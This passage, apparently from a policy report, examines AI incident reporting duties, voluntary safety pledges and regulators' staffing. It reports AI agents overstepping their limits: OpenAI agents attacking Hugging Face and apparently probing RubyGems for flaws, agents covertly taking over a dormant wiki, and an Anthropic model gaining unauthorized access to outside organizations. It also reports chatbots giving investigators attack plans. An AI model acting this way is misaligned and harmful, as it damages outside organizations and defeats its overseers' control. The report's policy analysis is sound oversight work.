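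OpenAI chose to file a report about Hugging Face, which left the question unsettled. Its other incidents came closer to testing the duty to report. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that the AI Office knew of the incident but had received no formal report. OpenAI said its agents had used the service for harmless tasks, and that it couldn't confirm the claim that they had tried to exploit security flaws.

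Agents had also taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months in the spring and used it to exchange about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this too, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. Euractiv reports that OpenAI hadn't reported the incident, but The Next Web reports that the Commission confirmed receiving a report and wouldn't say when OpenAI had sent it. Without that date, outsiders can't tell whether any report met the standard of "without undue delay".

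It isn't clear which deadline in the code applied to the takeover of the wiki, because nobody had shown that it caused measurable harm. The Act's definition of a serious incident, quoted by DLA Piper (2025), covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. Agents filling an abandoned website with messages to each other don't clearly fit any of these categories, though a regulator would want to know about it.

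The AI Office has since used its new powers, the strongest of any regulator, to question OpenAI and Anthropic. It sent both companies formal requests after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), as relayed by Constantin (2026) in *AI must remain under human direction*. Anthropic's case concerned a model that had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. In November, four months after the Hugging Face attack, the Commission was still asking both companies for more information, including how many incidents had happened and where the EU was affected, as Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

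### What should trigger a report

Governments could respond to these cases by requiring companies to report more kinds of event, but the Forum warns that broad definitions can make serious incidents hard to find among many trivial ones, and that vague definitions lead companies to report inconsistently. The Forum's members would have to file the reports, so they have an interest in a narrow reporting requirement, but the problem is real. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. At a hypothetical rate of one reportable run in a million, each billion runs would produce 1,000 reports. The AI Office has just over 125 employees, many of whom do other work.

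Definitions can also be too narrow. If a law requires reports only after deaths or a billion dollars in damage, officials will mostly receive reports of events they have already seen on the news. Arnold and Llerena also object that the deception category requires developers to settle difficult questions before reporting, when the reports are supposed to help answer them. They propose covering events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced capabilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or that expose failures of safety or security. They want an agency to adjust the list as it learns which reports are useful.

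The Forum would handle near misses through voluntary information sharing instead. That would limit the number of formal reports, and companies might speak more freely. But voluntary sharing works only if someone at the company recognizes a warning and chooses to pass it on. OpenAI's staff saw several warnings before July and didn't recognize how serious they were. A duty to report near misses would at least make companies consider whether a warning was serious enough to report.

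One compromise would be to require companies to record every suspicious event but report only some. METR wants companies to do something similar themselves, by logging such incidents systematically and investigating the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder. If the law also let officials inspect the logs, they could look for patterns without reading thousands of separate notices.

A company that expects to be fined for what it reports also has a reason to look less carefully for incidents, because the reporting deadline starts only when it discovers one. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that say nothing. The EU has tried to reduce the fear of reporting by stating that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. But the Commission can fine companies for supplying incomplete information, which might make them hesitate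 to report before they know all the facts.

Short deadlines make that worse if the first report has to explain the cause. The Forum wants to give companies time for proper analysis. So do Arnold and Llerena, who suggest a simple notice first and a fuller account later. In the Medicare case, a two-line notice in August would have helped Australia more than a careful email in September. Lighter penalties for prompt reports and heavier ones for concealment would help too, though a regulator can punish concealment only if it has another way to learn of the incident.

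### Why the known cases may mislead

Outsiders know about these incidents because a victim noticed, researchers went looking, or a company decided to publish. KQED points out that only OpenAI and Anthropic among frontier developers have disclosed containment failures. The lack of such disclosures from Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the Chinese companies is only weak evidence that their models behaved better, especially since METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehavior across all the major AI companies.

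OpenAI's published list of cases has the same problem. In September the company announced a framework for reporting misbehavior by its agents faster and published several new cases. By October 16 it had published 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Its agents may have misbehaved unusually often in those months, or reviewers may simply have searched those months more thoroughly, so a company that publishes 19 cases may well be safer than one that publishes none.

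A rise in reports next year wouldn't by itself show that AI had become more dangerous, because New York's law will take effect, companies will search their records with better tools, and some will disclose incidents they would previously have kept quiet. To separate these effects, officials would need to know how many runs each company had examined and how many incidents it had found. None of the state laws requires incident reports to include these figures.

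The typical delay is probably also longer than the measured delays suggest, because the table includes only incidents that somebody has disclosed. If a company discovered a break-in last June and still hasn't told anyone, the delay is already longer than Australia's, but nobody outside the company can count it.

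## Whether voluntary agreements have closed the gap

No law clearly required companies to report most of these incidents, so officials depended on what the companies chose to tell them. Developers have been promising governments more openness since 2023, usually in joint pledges announced at a summit or at the White House. Outsiders can later check whether a company kept its pledge if the wording is specific and the result is visible.

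### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. These included testing their models for dangers, sharing information about risks with each other and with governments, and protecting their models' weights from theft. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. The companies intended to keep to the commitments until regulations covered the same issues.

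The July text applied only to models more powerful than GPT-4 and all others already released, so a company whose models remained less powerful than GPT-4 had promised nothing about them. The September text fixed this by covering any model more powerful than the company's previous best.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores the 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the commitments, using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every company separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the remaining cases. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%.

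| Promise | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Belong to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 |
| Share non-public information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the kinds of risk listed in the pledge | 2 |

The average hides some odd results. Companies scored 92% on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no such models and passed automatically. On protecting model weights they averaged 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but that can't be right. Each company could earn three points, and none of the other five earned all three, so the average can't exceed 21%.)

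A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because most of the commitments didn't oblige anyone to publish evidence. Google scored zero for sharing information with governments, although Fortune (2025) reported that it had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute for testing. A high score doesn't prove that the commitments changed a company's behavior, either. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies would do that anyway to attract customers.

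The promise to share information with governments matters most for the transparency gap. OpenAI and Anthropic earned credit for it by signing testing agreements with the US institute in August 2024, 13 months after making the pledge. Google and Microsoft made the same promise on the same day but didn't sign with CAISI until May 2026, almost three years later. California's SB 53 went from introduction to effect in only a year, which weakens the common argument that voluntary agreements are faster than law.

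### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main terms. Signatories promised to publish safety frameworks, assess their models' risks, set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and explain what they will do if a model reaches one. They also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they can't keep the risk below the threshold.

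Publication is the easiest part to check. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published a frontier AI safety policy, or 60% of the signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

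Three of the twelve companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had adopted frameworks before the summit, and *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI policy, describes the Seoul commitments as drawing inspiration from them. The pledge may have led the other nine, including Meta and Microsoft, to adopt theirs. This is probably the clearest success of any of these agreements.

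The frameworks are weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve on 65 criteria, many of them taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The standard is harsh because those industries have had decades to develop their practices. But a company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the field being new explains only part of the low scores.

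Every company scored below 25% on risk tolerance, meaning how much risk it will accept, which is the measure most relevant to the Seoul promise. Many frameworks use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. A company can therefore claim to have set a threshold, as it promised, while outsiders cannot tell when a model has crossed it. SaferAI also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification. Its scores cover only what companies wrote down, so actual practice could be better or worse.

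Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a report on its safety testing shows how little happens when a company appears to break a pledge. When Fortune asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model, Google didn't say in its statement. In August, the activist group PauseAI published an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of violating its commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google could argue that a late report still kept the promise, since the Seoul text sets no deadline. Even if Google did break it, the lawmakers had no way to enforce it.

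### A promise to pause

Publishing a document is easy for a company. Anthropic took on something much more demanding in its first safety framework, in 2023, when it promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures, but it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the world could end up less safe. In November Amodei rejected a pause for similar reasons, writing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe companies could not build it safely.

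The argument is reasonable, and it reflects the same incentives that lead companies to under-invest in coordination. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise. A pledge to pause regardless of what rivals do is useful only if it holds when rivals don't pause, and Anthropic dropped this one before it was tested. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, organized a statement in November 2026 calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and the organizers gave the decision to drop the pledge as one of their reasons.

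Dropping the commitment didn't necessarily break the Seoul pledge, which Anthropic had also signed. Each company sets its own thresholds and can revise them, so even the promise not to develop a dangerous model depends on how the developer defines danger.

Companies sometimes pause, but OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 followed incidents and were too short to weaken its position much. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. That may well be true, but a government can't plan around sacrifices that a company chooses case by case.

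Anthropic has kept a less demanding promise, since by November it had begun working with embedded evaluators. So far, developers' pledges have been a better guide to what they will disclose or let outsiders see than to whether they will hold back a model.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. "Super intelligence" is Trump's term for AI in general. The chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed, as did OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign.

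The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that each company should establish:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
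3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. They accepted that putting the measures into law might eventually make sense, but for now the accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

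Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the companies already followed several of these practices, and that their existing safeguards don't always work. OpenAI, for example, had controls before the Hugging Face attack. Internal audit would be a bigger change for many developers, since seven of the twelve frameworks SaferAI examined scored zero on it.

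According to Duball, the New York Times reported on the day the accord was signed that OpenAI had ignored staff members' security concerns months before the Hugging Face attack. This is the best argument for the accord, because a board committee that heard directly from the people running the controls might have taken those concerns more seriously.

*Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Trump told reporters the companies are "going to be policing each other". But under the accord's four layers, the reports go to each company's own board. Google doesn't get to read OpenAI's audit, and neither does the government. The accord could make companies safer without giving officials any new information.

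He defended self-policing by saying that the complexity of AI models would make them very hard for outsiders to examine. The accord undercuts this argument, since the six companies agreed to let outside auditors examine their controls, as METR and Redwood Research had already done at OpenAI.

### What the signatories have done since

The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies. (Reports of the meeting list SpaceX in place of xAI.) *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must set up its internal team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Companies face no penalty for missing that deadline. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports January deadlines for control standards and board reviews.

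The accord could bring in auditors a year before Illinois starts requiring audits on January 1, 2028. But its deadlines are in an awkward order, because companies have to hire auditors before agreeing on standards for the controls those auditors will check.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. It is a good question, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance services and she would benefit from a rule favoring accredited auditors. The accord has the same weakness as the Illinois law, because each company hires its own auditor.

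Policy groups disagree about how much the accord is worth. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) calls it a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other governance questions unanswered. Cato generally prefers self-regulation, so its reservations are stronger evidence than its praise. Tom Wheeler of Brookings, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, argued in September, before the signing, that AI safety needs more than self-regulation (*Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*). In October he objected that the accord lets companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, 2026). The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) likewise argues for binding enforcement or federal oversight to support the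 accord.

*AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, described the accord as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The Center's November statement about Anthropic, one of the six signatories, suggests that the accord did little to reassure the Center.

Wheeler's objection fits the text best. The four layers are a sensible structure, but companies decide what each one contains. As a partial remedy for all such pledges, Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly after six months on what they did about each commitment. For the accord, those reports would be due at the end of March 2027.

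### What developers share with each other

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, runs the main channel through which developers exchange warnings. Its member companies signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists the three kinds of information it covers:

- vulnerabilities, such as "jailbreaks", which are ways to get around a model's safeguards
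- threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model
- capabilities of concern, such as the ability to help with biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act autonomously

The information goes to other companies that have signed the agreement. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared all three kinds of information, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for handling questions that could help either a researcher or an attacker. The update doesn't include the number of warnings shared or an example of a danger that one averted, so outsiders can't verify from it how useful the agreement has been.

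The Forum's founding mandate includes sharing information with governments. But the February update, published more than two and a half years after the Forum began, lists channels to governments as a future aim, to be set up "as needed". A company can pass the same information to officials separately, but the agreement itself does more to close the information gap between competitors than the gap between developers and governments.

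### Antitrust law

Antitrust law prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that fear of an investigation may deter developers from testing models together, sharing information and pooling resources, even when doing so would clearly be beneficial.

American companies also have less guidance than they used to. The Biden administration withdrew guidelines from 2000 that had described "safety zones" for collaboration between competitors, including joint research, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains. In February 2026 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on whether to issue new guidance, which a submission published by the Mercatus Center welcomed as timely. The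 International Center for Law & Economics argues that the main harm comes from projects that companies narrow, delay or abandon because they are unsure of the law. This is plausible, but abandoned projects leave little evidence, so nobody knows how much safety work this legal uncertainty has prevented.

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. If Anthropic tells Google about a new jailbreak, customers lose nothing, and the Forum's agreement shows that companies can legally arrange such exchanges. An agreement among the leading developers to release models more slowly is much riskier, because it would limit what customers can buy. Amodei's plan to pace frontier development therefore needs government help. Congress could exempt the companies from antitrust law, but the president can't do so by signing an accord.

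Antitrust law doesn't explain why governments know so little. It restricts agreements between competitors, and a company that sends its test results to CAISI isn't making an agreement with a competitor.

### Agreements between governments

Governments have also made voluntary agreements with each other. The Seoul Declaration of 2024 called for a larger international network of AI safety institutes, and ten members, including the United States, Britain, the EU and Japan, launched one that November. The network helps its members develop and compare testing methods, but it doesn't give them a right to test anyone's models. Its first joint test used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. That was a sensible way to compare methods, but the members learned nothing from it about unreleased models.

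During President Xi Jinping's state visit in September 2026, the United States and China took steps toward a hotline for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But governments can only share what they know, and American officials might not have been able to explain the Hugging Face attack before July 20, because OpenAI hadn't yet worked out that its own agents were responsible.

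The hotline hasn't led to broader cooperation so far. Days after the visit, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). The administration had taken a similar line at the United Nations in September 2025, when Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI by international bodies.

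Companies have been more willing to propose international arrangements, at least ones they would help run. At the G7 meeting in 2026, AI executives offered to share some oversight responsibilities with governments through a common framework for setting standards. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) supports the offer if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable. Without those conditions, companies would have the most influence over the standards governments later used to judge them.

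Britain has the most ambitious plan. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Of these, disclosure could most help governments that now learn about incidents late or by chance.

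The obvious difficulty is getting American support, since most frontier developers are American. But a promise to disclose incidents falls far short of central control by an international body, so Washington could accept it without contradicting Kratsios. The plan could also delay legislation in Britain, because Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, as Business Quarter reported in December. Until Britain has such a law, its AI Security Institute will need developers' permission to test their models, even with a non-binding compact in place.

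### Whether other governments get the same access

Most other governments don't get the same level of access to American models as the US government. Britain comes closest. The EU has stronger legal powers than either country but less of a record of early testing.

| Government | Main route to information about American models | Can it compel developers? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Testing agreements with CAISI, and up to 30 days of early access under the June 2026 order | No, under these arrangements |
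| Britain | Voluntary testing by the AI Security Institute, sometimes before release | No |
| European Union | Safety frameworks, risk reports and formal requests under the AI Act | Yes, since August 2026 |
| Australia | In the Medicare case, an email from OpenAI 83 days after the breach | No dedicated AI safety law |

Britain's access can still be inadequate, as its hurried testing of GPT-6 Astra showed. The EU can require OpenAI and Anthropic to answer its questions, but they haven't answered quickly.

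The voluntary agreements were not designed to give every government equal access. The Seoul commitments ask companies to share sensitive details, as appropriate, with trusted bodies such as their home governments, which for most frontier developers means the US government. The US government can also influence who else gets a model early, as it did when it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. A US ally's access may therefore depend on American policy as well as the developer's goodwill.

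### What pledges can deliver

Voluntary agreements have produced real results. All of CAISI's testing of unreleased American models depends on them, and so does Britain's. Without them, officials in both countries would have had to wait until the models were released or a law gave them access. The Seoul pledge also helped spread safety frameworks, which the EU and California then made part of their rules. After twelve companies had published frameworks, the industry had less reason to call them impractical.

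Voluntary agreements haven't given governments a dependable way to check what companies say or to stop companies from going back on their commitments. They also haven't covered every developer, and those that stay out lose little. Companies that sign can usually satisfy the wording without doing anything difficult.

Pledges may also make legislation less urgent. The White House can point to the accord when it opposes a federal law, and Duball describes it as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that advances in the technology had "rendered obsolete" the proposals in an earlier report by the House's AI task force, and that agreement was "elusive". This is an example of the pacing problem, though Congress had failed to agree on a law long before anyone signed the accord.

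Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and it can be one if officials learn from it. After December 31, the task force could ask each company which auditor it hired, what the auditor may examine and whether the government can read the results. Six auditors' names would show that the companies had met the deadline, but officials would learn much more from the audit reports.

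## What officials say and how many staff they have

Audit reports and incident filings help a government only if it employs people who can understand them and has leaders willing to act on what they learn. Officials and the experts around them complain that both are in short supply, and staffing and budget figures support at least part of that complaint.

### The New York Times interviews

On September 27, 2026, The New York Times published an investigation titled "As A.I. Accelerates, Governments Are Increasingly Being Left Behind". According to a newsletter post summarizing the article, *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026), the reporters held more than 20 interviews with lawmakers, technologists and policy experts. Sean Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told them that "there are no adults in this room". The newspaper concluded that policymaking had seldom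 fallen so far behind a technology. It reported that laws from 2024 were achieving little, many bills never reached a vote, and governments were quickly forgetting their own summits.

Only some of the reasons in the article concern speed or knowledge. A British member of Parliament who had worked on AI policy said that governments think in years, not in weeks or months, and many governments lack technical know-how. But the article also cites national politics, divisions between countries and the fear of falling behind in an economic and military race. Many countries are waiting to see what the United States and China do. A faster, better-informed legislature would still face these problems.

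Two of the article's examples support this reading. Representative Ted Lieu filed a bill to require a "kill switch" for AI soon after the Hugging Face attack, but he couldn't interest enough colleagues. In Brussels, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen gathered senior officials on September 4 to prepare a speech mainly about AI. The commissioners already knew about the attack, but they were unsure whether tougher rules would hurt Europe if nobody else followed, and they had reached no conclusion when the article appeared.

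Twenty-odd interviews can show why people think governments are behind, but they are poor evidence of how many officials think so. Reporters look for people with something striking to say, so they are unlikely to interview a civil servant who believes the AI Act is going reasonably well. The 272 experts who rated AI's risks in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* are a larger group, and they considered governance failure a severe risk. But they were judging how bad such a failure could be, not whether rules were keeping up.

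The interviews also cannot show that the gap has widened. *How Nations Are Losing a Global Race to Tackle A.I.'s Harms*, a post by Tony on a City University of New York blog, excerpts a 2023 New York Times article of the same name, whose main point was that governments move too slowly to keep up with AI. The complaint may be more justified now, but the Times was already making it when the leading models were far weaker.

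### Counting the staff

None of the three main public bodies that examine frontier models existed before November 2023, so public capacity to examine them has grown since then. UK AISI had roughly 100 employees by May 2026, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Transformer reported in July that this was more than three times CAISI's staff, which implies CAISI had at most about 33.

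The EU AI Office is larger, with more than 125 people, but its AI safety unit has only about 40, according to Parekh. In June 2026 the Commission appointed a 60-member scientific panel on frontier models. Its members are independent experts, not full-time staff. Under the AI Act, they can formally alert the AI Office if they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The Commission appointed them ten months after the duties on general-purpose models began and two months before it could enforce those duties.

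### CAISI's budget

The American figures allow the best comparison over time. Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology. The leading time horizon has grown as much as 27-fold since March 2025. This has probably made CAISI's tests more expensive, though it doesn't mean CAISI needs 27 times as many testers. To find out whether a model can do three days of skilled work, somebody has to design a task that long and, ideally, pay a specialist to attempt it.

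President Biden's budget request for fiscal 2025 included $50 million for CAISI's predecessor, according to the Center for AI Policy's *Statement on President's FY25 Budget Request* (2024), but Congress provided a fifth of that.

A $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, split over fiscal 2025 and 2026, raised CAISI's funding to about $15 million a year. In November 2026, after both fiscal years had ended, ABC News reported that CAISI's allocation was back to $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Transformer had reported in July that the British budget was "almost six times" CAISI's. The two comparisons are fairly consistent, since eight times $10 million is $80 million and almost six times $15 million is just under $90 million.

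IFP, a science and technology policy think tank, estimated what CAISI needs by adding up the cost of the staff, computing and programs required for its assigned duties. A "limited" CAISI could run basic evaluations and set baseline standards but would have to neglect many secondary duties. An "equipped" one would cost more than three times as much. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a further expansion, including secure computing facilities that would cost $155–275 million to set up.

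| CAISI's funding, actual and proposed | Per year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million |
| Fiscal 2026, including the loan | about $15 million |
| House bill, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million |
| IFP's "limited" version | $26 million |
| IFP's "equipped" version | $84 million |
| Federation of American Scientists' proposal | $67–155 million |

Both groups want a bigger CAISI and may have overestimated its needs. Even so, the loan brought CAISI to only 58% of the lower estimate, and the House bill would bring it to 77%.

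That bill, which would also establish CAISI in statute, passed the House science committee unanimously in June. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer attributes the lower figure to a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire, saying that nobody yet knew the right number. If the bill became law, Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

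Opposition from the companies doesn't seem to explain the small budget. ABC News reports that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. (OpenAI may prefer a well-funded partner that can't compel it to do anything to a regulator that can.)

### Pay, turnover and influence

Money for new posts would help only if CAISI could fill them. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* says that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the pay cap for the vast majority of government workers. Federal hiring rules also slow recruitment. The Federation is proposing a national laboratory, so it has reason to stress the problem, but a pay gap that large is hard to dismiss.

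Some people take government jobs anyway. The Star reports that a computer scientist named Davies, whose team at UK AISI simulates attacks on AI systems, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. In July Transformer described CAISI's technical talent as some of the best in Washington and named Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) reports that Christiano was on OpenAI's board by the end of November. A headcount does not reflect the expertise CAISI lost when he left.

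CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into the job. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has been filling in.

Staff numbers are an even poorer measure of influence. When the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, CAISI seems to have tested the technology only days before it went offline. But Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, and that CAISI's evaluations apparently had little effect on it. UK AISI can't regulate anyone either, but its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, so its findings can easily reach someone who can use them.

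Transformer also notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. This fits the difference in staff size but isn't conclusive, because the companies write those documents and may have had to leave out flaws that CAISI found in classified tests.

### Who advises Congress

Legislators need technical advice of their own, especially now that CAISI has stopped publishing its reports. Congress had an in-house technology think tank, the Office of Technology Assessment, until Republicans under Newt Gingrich closed it in 1995. *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI* (Moran, 2026) argues for rebuilding it.

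*An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) reports critics' complaint that politicians can't grasp how rapidly AI is changing if they don't use it. The critics have a point about speed, since anyone who gave a chatbot the same hard task every six months would notice the improvement. But a senator who used one every day would still learn nothing about unreleased models or how a company monitors its agents.

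Congress can call on its own investigative agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In November 2026 the GAO reported on a test in which its investigators pretended to be planning attacks. According to Kornbluh, four leading chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, each took less than 12 hours to give them usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid. The investigators needed no agreement with the companies to run the test, and legislators could read the results.

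### Whether governments could use AI to catch up

A government that can't hire enough specialists might get more work out of the ones it has by giving them AI. Vaintrob (2025) argued for this in *The AI Adoption Gap*, an April study from the research organization Forethought. At the time, private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public-sector ones to be AI-related, and public employees reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. In a sign of progress, civilian agencies had disclosed more than twice as many uses of AI in 2024 as in 2023.

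Vaintrob expected the gap between government and industry to grow, partly because a fixed delay matters more when AI improves faster. By METR's figures, when time horizons doubled every 131 days, an agency using year-old models had AI with about one-seventh of the latest time horizon (2^(365/131) ≈ 7). With a doubling every 3.6 months, the fraction is about one-tenth.

Some of what Vaintrob described hasn't changed much. In April 2026 the GAO found that agencies were struggling to recruit specialists who could evaluate contractors' AI proposals and didn't systematically share information with each other, according to *THE COST OF STAYING AHEAD* (City Zero, 2026). Adoption also still looks uneven, since the Defense Department's NSA had access to Mythos Preview that month and CISA did not.

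The study counted the use of AI by the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) as a possible sign that adoption was speeding up. Schneier on Security's *AI in Government* (2025) is more critical. It notes that DOGE replaced an organization that had given agencies technical support, and that DOGE reportedly had instructions to cut agencies' resources. It attributes the problem to the aims of the people behind the technology. An agency can therefore adopt more AI and still lose capacity to regulate.

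Vaintrob's suggestions include having NIST use AI to test new models quickly, and giving legislators tools that check a draft bill against existing statutes or look for compromises among thousands of submissions. AI could also help with incident reports. Officials might receive many more of these if governments broadened the definition of an incident. These are sensible uses, and Vaintrob warns that agencies that put off adopting AI may have to do it in a hurry during a crisis, with less time for testing and security.

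For legislation, though, much of the delay comes after the drafting. The RAISE Act needed 22 months to take effect, and New York's legislature accounted for only about three of them. If AI had reduced those three months to one day, the act would still have needed more than 18 months.

Faster paperwork may not lead to better decisions. Broughel (2026) argues in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that agencies whose incentives stay the same will use AI to produce better-looking justifications for what they were going to do anyway. He wants reforms that hold agencies accountable for outcomes. Nick Caputo, whose more optimistic essay Broughel was answering, agrees that agencies need incentives to use AI in the right ways.

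A more specific danger for AI regulators is that they could come to depend on the companies they regulate. If the AI Office used a developer's model to summarize that developer's risk report, the summary could leave out something important, through error or because of how the company had trained the model. An office with 40 safety staff might not have time to read the original. Vaintrob recognizes this danger and recommends that governments hire technical people who can test AI systems independently. Using AI well would therefore require some of the specialists that governments are already struggling to hire.

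### Public demand for rules

Legislators can hardly blame a lack of public concern. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, a poll AP-NORC published in October 2026, 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast and only 8% said too slowly. This is evidence of demand for rules or a slowdown, but not that the gap between AI development and rule-making is widening, because people can think AI is moving too fast without knowing what the law requires or how quickly it is changing.

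Congress had not responded to that demand by the fall. In September, some House Democrats asked the Speaker to delay a recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026). The chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee said a vote on AI legislation probably wouldn't come until 2027, Parekh reports.

A New York Times poll found that 61% of likely voters opposed building the data centers that power AI. That may help explain why, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026), the only AI measure Congress could plausibly have passed before the November elections was a fairly weak one about electricity bills.
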